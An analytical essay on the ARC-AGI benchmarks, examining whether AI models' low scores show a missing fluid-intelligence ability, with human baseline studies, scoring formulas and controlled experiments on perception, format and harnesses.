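# Do tasks that are easy for humans but hard for AI reveal a missing ingredient? The case of ARC-AGI

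## The argument and the tests it rests on

ARC-AGI (Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence) is a series of puzzle tests that people tend to solve at first sight and that AI systems, for years, mostly failed. François Chollet, a French software engineer and AI researcher, published the first version in 2019. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop, has since released two more versions and runs yearly competitions on them. Chollet and the Foundation argue that if a person can solve a small unfamiliar puzzle in half a minute, and a model that writes working software cannot, the model must lack something the person has. They call this missing ability fluid intelligence, the ability to solve a new kind of problem without having learned it beforehand.

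The newest version, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of small games that come without rules or a stated goal. At its launch on 25 March 2026, ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported scores of 100% for people and 0.26% for frontier AI. By 17 November, less than eight months later, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%, though Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives 70.3% for the same model under the stricter of ARC Prize's two test conditions. Either models acquired the missing ability in that time, or the low scores measured something else, or the high scores do now.

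### Moravec's paradox, and where Chollet differs

People noticed long before ARC that machines struggle with things humans find easy. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) describes how this became clear in robotics, his own field. By 1965 computers could prove theorems in logic and geometry. In the early 1970s laboratories at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to such computers, and the results came as a shock. The reasoning programs did about as well as college freshmen, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed. Two decades later Carnegie Mellon had computers that played grandmaster chess if somebody typed in the moves, but the robots available to move the pieces were complex and unreliable. Moravec wrote that, in hindsight, "reasoning is much easier than perceiving and acting", an observation known as Moravec's paradox.

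Moravec's explanation is evolutionary. Our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain became efficiently organised for both. Every human and most animals have these skills, so nobody admires them. Rational thinking, such as that used in chess, is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old. Moravec thinks people are not very good at it but had no competition until computers arrived. He roughly estimated that the average computer of 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal at chess or theorem-proving, and a million times less capable at perception and movement.

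Moravec's explanation does not fit ARC well, even though ARC looks like another case of the same pattern and his list of what machines were bad at included "intuitive and visual problem solving". An ARC puzzle requires working out an abstract rule, which is one of the young skills that he found computers picked up first. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) also tried to keep perception out of the test, and explains in *ARC-AGI-3* that it made the games turn-based because it wanted the difficulty to lie in reasoning. Chollet thinks models lack a way of coping with novelty, however old or young the skill involved. On this account, a model could process the images perfectly and still fail a puzzle unlike anything in its training.

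The two accounts overlap on the basic notions that ARC presupposes (objects, simple geometry, counting). According to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), children typically acquire these before the age of four. They are old skills in Moravec's sense. If a model fails because it does not treat a patch of coloured cells as one object, Moravec's explanation fits the failure at least as well as Chollet's.

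### Intelligence as efficiency

Chollet gave the theory behind the tests in a 2019 paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He objected to measuring AI by its skill at particular tasks. Developers can make a program that beats every human at Go by building their own knowledge of the game into it, or by letting it practise on as many games as their computers can generate. Neither method necessarily makes the program any better at a game it has never played. Chollet therefore argued that a skill score means little unless we know what the system started with and how much practice it had.

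He therefore defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much skill a system gains from a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. Priors are what the system brings to the task. Experience is what it gets from the task, in examples or practice. A third quantity, generalisation difficulty, is how far the test cases go beyond the practice cases; without it a system could score well by learning easy things quickly. Stripped of its weightings, the formula comes to this:

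intelligence ≈ average over many tasks of (skill reached × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

If two systems with the same priors reach the same level at a new game, one after ten rounds and the other after ten million, they are equally skilled, but the first is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition. In the full version, Chollet measures the terms by the lengths of computer programs. Generalisation difficulty, for instance, is the share of the shortest program for the test cases that one would still have to find, given the shortest program that fits the practice cases. There is no general method for computing such lengths, so the formula is a guide for building tests, and nobody can simply calculate it for a given model.

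ARC tries to hold prior knowledge and experience constant. All its tasks draw on the same few priors, which Chollet, following work in developmental psychology, calls core knowledge, and every test taker gets the same few examples. Differences in score should then reflect differences in how efficiently test takers learn. This seems reasonable when comparing two people, but less so when comparing a person with a language model, because the model has already trained on much of the written internet, and perhaps on a great many ARC-like puzzles too, and its score doesn't account for that training.

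### From grids to games

An ARC-AGI-1 task consists of a few demonstration pairs, typically three, each with an input grid and an output grid, and then one or more test inputs for which the test taker has to construct the output. Grids go up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. The test taker has two attempts at each test input. Here is a small task, invented for illustration but of the usual kind, with digits for colours (0 black, 1 blue, 2 red, 3 green, 4 yellow):

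```
        pair 1                    pair 2                test
  input       output        input       output        input
2 0 0 0 0   0 0 0 0 0     3 0 1 1 0   0 0 0 0 0     4 0 0 1 1
0 0 1 1 0   0 0 2 2 0     0 0 0 0 0   0 0 0 0 0     0 0 0 0 0
0 0 1 1 0   0 0 2 2 0     0 0 0 0 0   0 0 0 0 0     0 1 1 1 0
0 0 0 0 0   0 0 0 0 0     1 1 0 0 0   3 3 0 0 0     0 0 1 0 0
1 0 0 0 0   0 0 0 0 0     1 1 1 0 0   3 3 3 0 0     1 0 0 0 0
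```

In the first pair, the input has a red cell in the corner, a blue block of four cells and a single blue cell. In the output, only the block is left, and it has turned red. Many rules would fit this pair. The shape that stays could be the upper one, the one on the right, the square or the one nearest the corner, and it could always turn red. The second pair rules out all of these. The new colour is green, so it must come from the corner cell. The shape that stays is at the lower left, is not a square, and is farther from the corner than the shape that disappears. A rule that still fits both pairs is to keep the largest shape and give it the corner cell's colour. The test input has three blue shapes instead of two, but the same rule applies. The T of four cells turns yellow and everything else turns black.

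Most people would do this in seconds and hardly notice the steps. They also see coloured patches, whereas a language model usually receives the grid as rows of digits and has to work out which cells touch.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but made the rules more complex. Some tasks apply several rules in sequence, and others use shapes as symbols whose meaning the solver has to infer. The average time a person needs rose from about 30 seconds to about 300. Early competitors had solved part of ARC-AGI-1 by brute force, trying combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples. ARC Prize advertised the new set as resistant to this method, under the slogan "Scale is not enough".

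Both sets give the solver everything at once, so ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes them as measures of "passive fluid intelligence". ARC-AGI-3 instead consists of 135 games, of which 25 are public. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and on each turn presses one of up to five keys, undoes the last move or clicks on a cell. Some games allow only a few of these actions. Nothing moves between turns. The instructions to the models begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." and then explain only how to reply, so the player has to find out what the keys do and what counts as winning. The first level is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

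The designers left out letters, digits, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". To test for novelty, they counted two games as too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined.

According to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, the games test four abilities. Exploration is acting to get information. Modelling is using what one has seen to work out how the game works, well enough to predict what happens next. Goal-setting is deciding what to aim for without being told, and planning and execution is finding a path to that goal and correcting it along the way. The Foundation scores a player by how many actions it needs compared with a human baseline. A single score covers all four abilities, so a model that never explores and a model that explores well but picks the wrong goal can both end up near zero.

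### The diagnosis, premise by premise

Put in order, the Foundation's case for a missing ability runs like this:

1. People solve the tasks on first contact, without training.
2. The tasks call for no knowledge beyond the core knowledge priors.
3. Each task differs enough from the others, and from anything public, that nobody can prepare for it.
4. So a test taker can only succeed by working out the solution on the spot, which takes fluid intelligence.
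5. AI models fail the tasks, though they do well at work that needs far more learning.
6. Nothing incidental, such as how the model receives the grid or what it can remember, accounts for the failure.
7. So the models lack fluid intelligence, or have much less of it than people do.

The third and sixth premises are the most open to attack, and the Foundation has itself given up the third for its older sets. Every task in ARC-AGI-1 and 2 is unique, but a lab can have a model write millions of new tasks of the same general kind, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning. The Foundation believes that something like this has happened, on purpose or not. As evidence it cites Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, whose reasoning on one task referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Those are the colours ARC uses, though the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor any colours. This is good evidence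 that the model was trained on ARC data. It is much weaker evidence for the millions of synthetic tasks, since the model could have picked up the colours from the public puzzles, which had been online since 2019. For ARC-AGI-3 the Foundation deliberately made the private games unlike the public ones.

For the sixth premise, the Foundation cites a game on which Anthropic's Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% once researchers had written a harness for it, software around the model that feeds it observations and passes on its moves. The Foundation concludes that perception and format were not the limit, since the model could evidently cope with the interface. This seems right, at least for that game.

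The conclusion is also more modest than it may look. The Foundation says the series exists to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and human-level AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It calls this gap "definitionally a moving target", and it never promised that adding one ingredient would close it. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, written in September 2026 after a near-perfect score, the Foundation recalled having said at launch that saturating the test would not be "proof of achieving AGI". So it takes a failed test to show that something is missing, and after a passed test it looks for the next thing that is missing. This is logically consistent, since passing may be necessary for general intelligence without being enough, but a critic can still ask what result would ever count against the theory.

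The Foundation has also changed its view of what is missing. It still holds that plain language models, which answer without a long chain of thought, retrieve and blend patterns from their training data and cannot handle even elementary tasks that are new. It credits reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, with "non-zero fluid intelligence", but argues that their reasoning works reliably only in domains that the underlying model already knows well and where answers can be checked exactly. Chollet and colleagues call these models' performance "fundamentally constrained to knowledge coverage", and they want new methods that separate reasoning from knowledge.

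They also assert, without much support, that human reasoning is not bound to knowledge in this way. But in the psychologist Peter Wason's card-selection task, most people misapply a simple "if–then" rule when it concerns letters and numbers, and many more apply it correctly when it concerns the legal drinking age. Dependence on familiar content may be a matter of degree in both humans and AI.

### The exchange with Dwarkesh Patel

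Much of the later dispute had already appeared by June 2024, when Chollet and Knoop launched the ARC Prize and Chollet debated the question with Dwarkesh Patel on Patel's podcast. No reasoning model was on the market yet. Chollet described a language model as a huge memory of small programs absorbed from text. In his account, the model responds to a prompt by fetching a program that fits and applying it. A bigger model stores more programs and so has more skills. On Chollet's definition it is no more intelligent, because it still cannot put together a new program when no stored one fits. ARC puzzles were meant to be cases where a new program is needed.

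Patel replied that models had kept improving as they grew, and that a larger network under pressure to compress what it has seen may learn general procedures where a smaller one had only stored instances. Patel added that people also rely heavily on familiar patterns, and that perhaps what we call reasoning is a large enough stock of patterns, well organised. Patel also asked what Chollet would conclude if a model did reach human scores on ARC. Chollet doubted that this would happen soon, and said that his conclusion would depend on how the model did it, because a model trained on millions of similar puzzles would still be relying on memory.

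This last answer matters most for what came later. It is consistent with the 2019 definition, which counts practice in the denominator. It also means that a high score cannot settle the argument unless both sides know what went into the model, which outsiders mostly do not.

### Four explanations for the same low scores

A missing ability is one of several possible explanations for why models fail these tasks. Another is that the format makes the grid hard for models to read, and that they could work out the rule if they perceived the grid properly. *ARC-AGI is a Vision Problem!*, a paper by Hu and colleagues that won an honourable mention in the 2025 competition, states this position in its title.

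A newer explanation concerns memory and applies mainly to the games, where a player may need hundreds of turns. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says the company was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-open problem in mathematics, did so badly at 2D puzzle games. OpenAI attributed the low scores to the official setup discarding the model's hidden reasoning after each move. The Foundation's Standard harness does let a model carry forward visible notes, and the Foundation maintains that a future AGI should manage with those. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* nonetheless quotes Chollet as accepting general settings that every customer can use, while ruling out harnesses made for the benchmark.

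The remaining explanation, training coverage, is that models fail at ARC because they have had little practice at anything like it and will succeed once they have had enough. The Foundation and its critics both use this explanation but draw opposite conclusions from it. Critics see ARC as an ordinary gap in the training data, of the sort that labs fill every few months, while Chollet sees the need for so much practice as the defect.

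Each explanation comes with a prediction about what should close the gap.

| Explanation | What keeps scores low | What should raise them |
|---|---|---|
| Missing ability | The model cannot work out a new rule or game on the spot | A change in how models learn or reason, which also helps on other unfamiliar tasks |
| Format and perception | The model misreads the grid | The same model and the same puzzle, in a form the model reads well |
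| Memory in the test setup | The harness discards earlier reasoning between turns | The same model and the same game, with its reasoning kept |
| Training coverage | The model has had little practice at this kind of task | Practice on similar tasks, with little gain elsewhere |

The predictions about format and memory are the easiest to check, because an experimenter can keep the model fixed and change one thing. More than one explanation can be true, and better visual perception might account for some of the gap on grids while retaining earlier reasoning might account for some of the gap on games. Telling a new ability from wider coverage is much harder, because labs change their training data and methods at the same time, and either change would produce a new model with a higher score. The test in the table is to look for gains on unfamiliar tasks that the lab had not prepared for, but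 identifying those tasks requires knowing what the model was trained on, and labs publish little about that.

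## How easy the tasks are for people

The argument that AI is missing an ability starts from people solving the tasks the first time they see them. Models' low scores would be much less puzzling if people scored low too. Human scores depend on whether they measure the average person or the best few in a group. Researchers have found untrained people who can solve almost every ARC task. But the average person fails many of the grid puzzles, and more than half of the testers' attempts at the public ARC-AGI-3 games ended before the last level.

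### ARC-AGI-1: online workers and students

ARC Prize lists a human score of 98% for ARC-AGI-1, but that score comes from one person, the better of two who tried the private tasks. In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) tested 1,729 people using the 800 public tasks. They recruited them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online jobs for pay. Most participants got five random tasks, and they were allowed three attempts at each. Average accuracy was 76.2% on the 400 training tasks and 64.2% on the 400 evaluation tasks, which are harder. With the usual two attempts, the averages were 72.6% and 60.2%.

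Yet 790 of the 800 tasks (98.8%) were solved by at least one person, although only ten to twelve people tried each. LeGris and colleagues therefore distinguish performance, which is what an online worker typically does at a given rate of pay, from competence, which is whether a human can solve the task at all. They consider competence the more durable measure.

Among the people given evaluation tasks, about a third solved every task they saw and one in six solved none. Some of this variation may be due to lack of interest, since the workers earned $10 almost regardless of their answers and a quarter of that group quit before finishing. The evaluation average falls to 55.9% if every missing answer counts as wrong and rises to 68.9% if every one counts as right.

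Supervised participants did better than unsupervised ones in one study, though this may partly reflect who agrees to be supervised. Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, used 75 of the training tasks. Forty people recruited from a university job board, with an experimenter present on a video call, solved 89.5% of them on average. Another 220 people working online without supervision averaged 80.1%, with individual scores ranging from 13.7% to 100%, after the researchers had removed everyone who solved ten tasks or fewer.

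Ahn and colleagues also looked for effects of practice. As the session went on, the online participants started drawing sooner but became slightly less accurate. This fits the Foundation's view that nobody can prepare for an ARC task, but tiredness could have hidden a small gain. Two hours is also very little practice compared with what a language model gets.

### ARC-AGI-2: the panel and the average tester

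At the launch of ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize (2025) described the new set as harder for AI "while maintaining the same relative ease for humans". Its leaderboard lists a human panel at 100%. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) describe the study behind this figure in *ARC-AGI-2*. They tested 407 members of the public on candidate tasks in a conference room and paid them $115 to $150 for 90 minutes, plus $5 for each task solved. On average, nine or ten people tried each task, according to ARC Prize's summary of the study, *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). A task could stay in the set if at least two people solved one or more of its test grids within two attempts.

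The 100% figure means that at least two people solved each task. It is not any one person's score, and it measures something different from the 98% for ARC-AGI-1. Individual testers solved 66% of the test grids they attempted, or 75% when Chollet and colleagues grouped the results by task. Epoch AI's *ARC-AGI-2* page gives an average human score of 60%.

Even these averages may be too high for the tasks on which ARC Prize ranks models. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, a LessWrong forum post, cites the study's chart of how many people solved each task. On average, about 4.8 of nine or ten people solved each of the 120 semi-private tasks, or 53% or lower. The post suggests that the 75% average is higher because it includes the easier public training tasks. If this is right, models overtook the average tester on ARC-AGI-2 when their scores passed the low fifties, well before nearing the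 panel's 100%.

The rule of two solvers also lets in some tasks that few people can solve. If only one person in ten can solve a task, the chance that at least two out of ten testers will solve it is still about 26%. Some tasks are also ambiguous by design, which is one reason ARC Prize allows two guesses. But the average may understate what people can do. Testers had 90 minutes and earned money for each task they solved, so, as the LessWrong post points out, they could earn the most by skipping the hard ones.

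Pooling results raises machines' scores too. In the 2020 competition on ARC-AGI-1, the best entry solved 20% of the private tasks, but 49% were solved by at least one team. Comparing a panel of people with a single model therefore makes the gap look wider than it is.

The average solving times in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1 and 300 seconds for ARC-AGI-2, are also less reliable than they look. Chollet and colleagues reported an average of 2.7 minutes (about 160 seconds) for a completed ARC-AGI-2 task. For ARC-AGI-1, LeGris and colleagues measured over four minutes per attempt on training tasks and over six and a half on evaluation tasks. Much of that time went into filling in the grid. In the online experiment by Ahn and colleagues, the median time before the first edit was 25 seconds, so 30 seconds is plausible for seeing the rule in one of the easier tasks, but a tenfold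 rise from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2 is less plausible.

The study is good evidence for the premise that the tasks need no special knowledge. Chollet and colleagues asked testers about their occupation, programming skill, mathematical background and experience with puzzles, and none of these clearly predicted how well the testers did.

### ARC-AGI-3: first attempts at unfamiliar games

The Foundation tested the games on people at a testing centre in San Francisco, in sessions held several times a week. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports on 458 participants, who received about $130 for 90 minutes plus $5 for each game they finished. They had the same brief instructions as the models and did not know that the games were related to AI. Each person could play a given game only once, though they could restart a level. About ten people tried each game. If fewer than two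 finished every level, the designers revised the game or left it out. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports 414 candidate games and 135 in the final benchmark.

The Foundation has published the results for the 25 public games. Players reached the end in 145 of 342 plays, or 42%. Leaving out lp85, which accounts for 54 of the plays, only raises the figure to 45%. All ten people who tried r11l finished it, while only 2 of 14 finished bp35. More than half of the players finished in only six of the games. The private games are probably harder for people, since the Foundation deliberately made the public ones easier.

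However, finishing a game is a strict test of whether people understood it. Of the twelve people who failed to finish bp35, at least eight had completed six or more of its nine levels, so most of them had clearly understood a good deal of the game.

### Scoring by actions

The benchmark's own score gives credit for unfinished games. It is called Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE), and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* sets it out as follows:

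level score = (baseline actions ÷ player's actions)², with a maximum of 1.15

game score = sum of (level number × level score) ÷ sum of all level numbers

A level the player does not complete scores zero. The game score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so a score of 100% requires completing every level. The total score is the average of the game scores. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can think for any length of time between moves without lowering its score.

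A hypothetical game has five levels (real ones have at least six) and a baseline of 10 actions per level. A player finishes the first three levels in 10, 20 and 40 actions and then gets stuck.

| Level | Weight | Actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 40 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |
| 4 | 4 | not completed | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | not completed | 0 | 0 |
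| Total | 15 | | | 1.6875 |

The player, who completed three of the five levels, gets a game score of 1.6875 ÷ 15, or 11.25%. If the same player had needed only 10 actions on each of those three levels, the score would have been 40%. Squaring sharply lowers the score for slow play. A model that completes only the first level, in 50 actions, gets 0.04 ÷ 15, or 0.27%. The Foundation would also stop the model at 50 actions, which is five times the baseline. The frontier models' scores at launch, which were below 1%, are therefore compatible with finishing the first level of every game very slowly.

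Sources give different maximums for a level score. The formula in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper applies the limit of 1.15 before squaring, which would allow a score of 1.32, although the paper's text gives the maximum as 115%. The Foundation's documentation also gives 1.15. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports an agent's results on the public games, with level scores stopping at 115%. The difference matters when a good player does badly on one level. If someone struggles on level 4 of the example game but easily beats the baseline on the other four levels, they can take up to 13 actions on level 4 and still score 100% for the game under the documented rule, or up to 29 under the formula as printed.

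At launch, the baseline was the second-best player on each level. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records that on 14 April 2026 the baseline became the median player, and the maximum score for a level rose from 1 to 1.15. The Foundation had found at least one level where a choice players made blindly early on could put the lowest action count out of reach, so a single lucky run could set the standard for everyone. It estimated that the changes added about half a percentage point to both human and AI scores.

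The "median player" baseline still somewhat overstates how well people do, because the Foundation takes the median only among those who completed the level, leaving out anyone who gave up earlier. Only two people completed the last level of bp35, and the slower of them sets the baseline under both the old rule and the new one.

In July 2026, OpenAI applied the same formula to the testers, using the Foundation's gameplay logs, and estimated that the average tester scored 48%. OpenAI was defending its own model's results at the time, so it had an interest in a low human figure. Still, the estimate is about what one would expect, given that testers finished 42% of plays and got partway through many of the others.

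The Foundation explains the 100% score for people by saying that its core claim is about solvability. Every game "was beaten by at least two humans, typically five or more", out of about ten ordinary people with no training. The published table supports this, with five or more finishers in 16 of the 25 games. In *momom2's Shortform*, the forum commenter momom2 calls the contrast between 100% for people and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the Foundation picked the measure that gave the result it wanted. That goes too far, because the Foundation states its rule openly and even two untrained finishers are enough to show that a game needs no special preparation. But the complaint is partly right, because 100% and 0.26% look like measurements on the same scale when printed side by side, although the first is a standard set by successful players and the second is an average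 that includes every failure. Comparing averages would have given roughly 48% against less than 1%, at least on the public games, which is still an enormous gap.

### What people get wrong

A human score measures how hard a task is for people but doesn't explain why a model fails it. Comparing people's mistakes with the model's is of limited help.

LeGris and colleagues compared their participants' wrong answers with those of two systems built on 2024 language models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Around 30% of the people's wrong answers had the wrong height or width, against roughly 10% of the systems'. About a tenth of the people's wrong answers copied a grid already on the screen, usually the test input, and the systems made this mistake less often. For both people and systems, correcting a wrong answer would mean changing 19% of the grid on average. But people and systems mostly gave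 different wrong answers, and LeGris and colleagues conclude that the systems do not solve the puzzles the way people do.

They also found that a second attempt helped people more, raising the number of tasks solved by 21 to 26%, compared with 7 to 9% for the systems. They see this as a sign that people are better at correcting themselves. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the people knew their first answer was wrong, while the GPT-4o system picked its answers in advance by a vote among thousands of programs it had written.

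Many human errors come from settling on the wrong rule. Ahn and colleagues found that people often made the same mistake independently of one another. On one pattern-completion task, three wrong answers were together more common than the correct one. Across tasks, difficulty for people rose with the complexity of the rule and was not significantly related to grid size or the number of colours. Finding the rule therefore seems to be the hard part for people, as the designers of ARC intended.

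We can't assume the same of a model, which may misread the grid before it looks for a rule. Its wrong answer can look the same whether it misread the grid or failed to find the rule.

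## Controlled experiments on why models fail

A model may fail a puzzle because it misreads the puzzle or because it misses the rule. Researchers can distinguish these causes by changing how the model receives the puzzle while keeping the rule the same. They have done this with pictures, text, memory and the number of examples, though mostly on models that newer ones have since outperformed.

### Pictures and text

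*Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits solving a puzzle into two steps. First, a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) describes each picture separately, so it can't compare the examples and pick up the rule. Then a model gets the descriptions along with the pictures and tries to find and apply the rule. If the score rises, better perception is the likely reason.

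On Mini-ARC, a set of puzzles with smaller grids, GPT-4o's score rose from 8% to 20%. On Bongard-LOGO, where the task is to decide whether a drawing fits a concept shared by other drawings, it rose from 62% to 73%. In the third set, ACRE, the task is to work out which objects make a board light up. LLaVA-1.5, a weak open model, solved 22% of these puzzles from the pictures alone, 34.5% with its own descriptions and 82.5% with descriptions by GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored 93% from the pictures, so most of the gap between the two models on ACRE came from how accurately they perceived the pictures.

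Wang and colleagues also read the models' reasoning and classified each failure by the first step that went wrong. About 80% of failures began with a misread picture. This method favours perception as the explanation, because it doesn't test whether a model that misread an example could otherwise have found the rule. In a sample of 50 Mini-ARC puzzles, the descriptions cut GPT-4o's perception errors from 39 to 24, but it still failed 37 puzzles. Its reasoning errors rose from 5 to 13, evidently because some of the misreadings had been hiding reasoning failures.

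The result also doesn't carry over directly to the official ARC tests, which give models the grids as text. GPT-4o did much better with text than with pictures. In *Understanding LLMs' Fluid Intelligence Deficiency*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave it 100 ARC-AGI-1 training tasks in several formats. The model solved 19 from rows of digits, 16 from digits and pictures together, and at most one from pictures alone.

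But text also causes problems. Wu and colleagues made 600 simple puzzles, each with a single operation such as moving or recolouring a shape. GPT-4o solved 98% of the recolouring puzzles but only 13% of the moving ones, even though it correctly located a shape's corners 91% of the time. When the researchers described the grids in sentences with coordinates, its score rose from 13% to 53% for moving and from 15% to 40% for copying, but fell from 96% to 72% for filling in closed shapes. A model can therefore read a grid correctly in a given format and still manipulate it poorly.

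*Think Visually, Reason Textually* (Zhang, Zang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models do better with pictures or text, first at finding the rule and then at applying it, on the 400 evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1. Three models scored about three points higher when they looked for the rule in pictures instead of text. They scored between 7 and 21 points lower when they applied the rule using pictures, because they lost track of individual cells. With pictures for finding the rule, text for applying it and a final visual check, OpenAI's o4-mini improved from 42.25% to 46.75%, but it still failed more than half the tasks. Unless there is a much better format that nobody has tried, format accounts for only a small part of o4-mini's failures.

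### Mazes and custom harnesses

Format can matter much more when a model has to act. In *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments*, Guruprasad, Rivera and colleagues (2026) built mazes with keys, doors, switches and gates, and varied the test conditions one at a time on 15 of them. Three models succeeded in 27 of 45 attempts when given a picture of the maze and a text description of its current state. Without the description, they succeeded in 5. Explaining how each mechanism works made no real difference, with 25 successes.

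The researchers then ran the main test on 50 other mazes, giving the models only pictures. Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen 3.6-27B succeeded in 6 of 150 attempts. They sometimes used keys and doors correctly, but they failed all 105 attempts that involved a switch. In 38 of these, the model stood on a working switch and could have opened the gate with a single action. Guruprasad and colleagues conclude that the models cannot discover what an unfamiliar object does. The models had learned about keys in training, but the switch appeared only as a circle on the floor.

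This would support the Foundation's diagnosis, but the evidence is weak. The main test used the one condition that had already eliminated most of the models' successes, so the models may not have noticed the circle or seen what changed. Guruprasad and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gap may be perceptual, that they tested only one unfamiliar mechanism, and that they have no human scores for comparison.

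ARC-AGI-3 sends its frames as text. The Foundation's main evidence that models can read them comes from a variant of the game TR87, on which a custom harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, BP35, the model scored 0% with or without the same harness. A harness can change several things at once, including what the model remembers and what strategy it follows, so the TR87 result shows that the model could read that game but doesn't show what it had been missing. The BP35 result is even less informative, because the model would also score 0% if the harness gave the wrong kind of help.

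*ARC-AGI-3* also concludes from such contrasts that gains from a harness don't carry over to games its designers haven't seen. But the paper names the three games for which the researchers built their harnesses, and TR87 isn't one of them. If that list is complete, the 97.1% on TR87 was itself a success on an unseen game. The Foundation's better reason for keeping custom harnesses off its official leaderboard is that their scores can be meaningless. To show this, it released one that gets 100% on every public game by replaying human moves.

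Another harness, PRO-LONG, let OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then one for combat, then one to predict the guards' patrols. It checked its predictions against what happened on the screen. ARC Prize counts this as the combined performance of the model and its tools, since the human testers had no such help. But Astra had to work out the game and wrote the tools itself, which is much closer to what ARC Prize wants to measure than replaying somebody's moves.

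### Right answers, unintended rules

So far, a correct grid has counted as evidence that the model found the rule. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, has questioned this for years. She and two colleagues created ConceptARC, introduced in *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023). It has ten puzzles for each of 16 basic concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different", and each puzzle has three test grids. The puzzles are meant to be easy for people. A solver who understands a concept should recognise it in all ten of its puzzles, however different they look.

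Mitchell's group later used these puzzles to test whether reasoning models find the rules the puzzles' designers intended. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for both the output grid and the rule behind it in words. Team members then judged whether each rule was the intended one, an unintended one that also fitted the examples, or wrong.

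In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini instead sorted the objects by size, breaking ties by colour number, and removed the first two. This rule fits every example but gives the wrong answer on the test grid. It also relies on the arbitrary numbers that stand for colours.

Given text and a moderate amount of reasoning, o3 solved 77% of the test grids, slightly more than the 73% that people solved from pictures. But about 27% of its correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% for people. When o3 was given pictures and could run Python code, it stated the intended rule for 40% of the test grids but produced the correct grid for only 29%. Without code, it got under 7% of the grids right from pictures. A model's score can therefore overstate how well it understands the rules when the tasks are given as text, and understate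 it when they are given as pictures.

The human figure is less certain than it looks, because the team couldn't classify 19% of the rules people gave for correct answers. People also saw colours while the models saw digits, and nobody has checked whether people would take similar shortcuts if they saw digits too. An unintended rule doesn't necessarily reflect bad reasoning. ARC's examples usually allow many rules, and people agree on one because they share a habit of seeing objects. The models' rules referred more to cells, rows and values, so the models may be reasoning competently from different priors. That would still be a gap, but more in core knowledge than in the ability to handle novelty.

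Beger and colleagues then tried a cruder test. They replaced the ten digits in ARC grids with symbols such as "!" and "?", which leaves every puzzle logically the same, so a solver who had fully grasped the rules would hardly be affected. GPT-5.2's score fell from about 79% to 65% on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1, and from 23% to 15% on those of ARC-AGI-2. The team thinks the model had become too used to the digits through training on ARC. Symbols might also be harder for it to process, and the experiment, which the team calls preliminary, doesn't separate the two explanations.

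Mitchell's most recent test, *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026), measures whether a model can use a rule in more than one way. Five models had to do five things with the rule of each ARC-AGI-1 training task: write it as a program, tell valid from invalid examples, make a new example, repair a broken one, and work backwards from an output to a possible input. Scores were 25 to 52 points lower when models had to pass all five than on the ordinary test. On 50 new puzzles, they passed all five only 1 to 8% of the time.

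Part of this drop is arithmetic, since a model that succeeds 90% of the time at each of five independent tests passes all of them only 59% of the time. Most of the models also ran with little reasoning, and the researchers didn't measure how many ordinary people would pass. But arithmetic can't explain why the models often contradicted a rule they had correctly written as a program.

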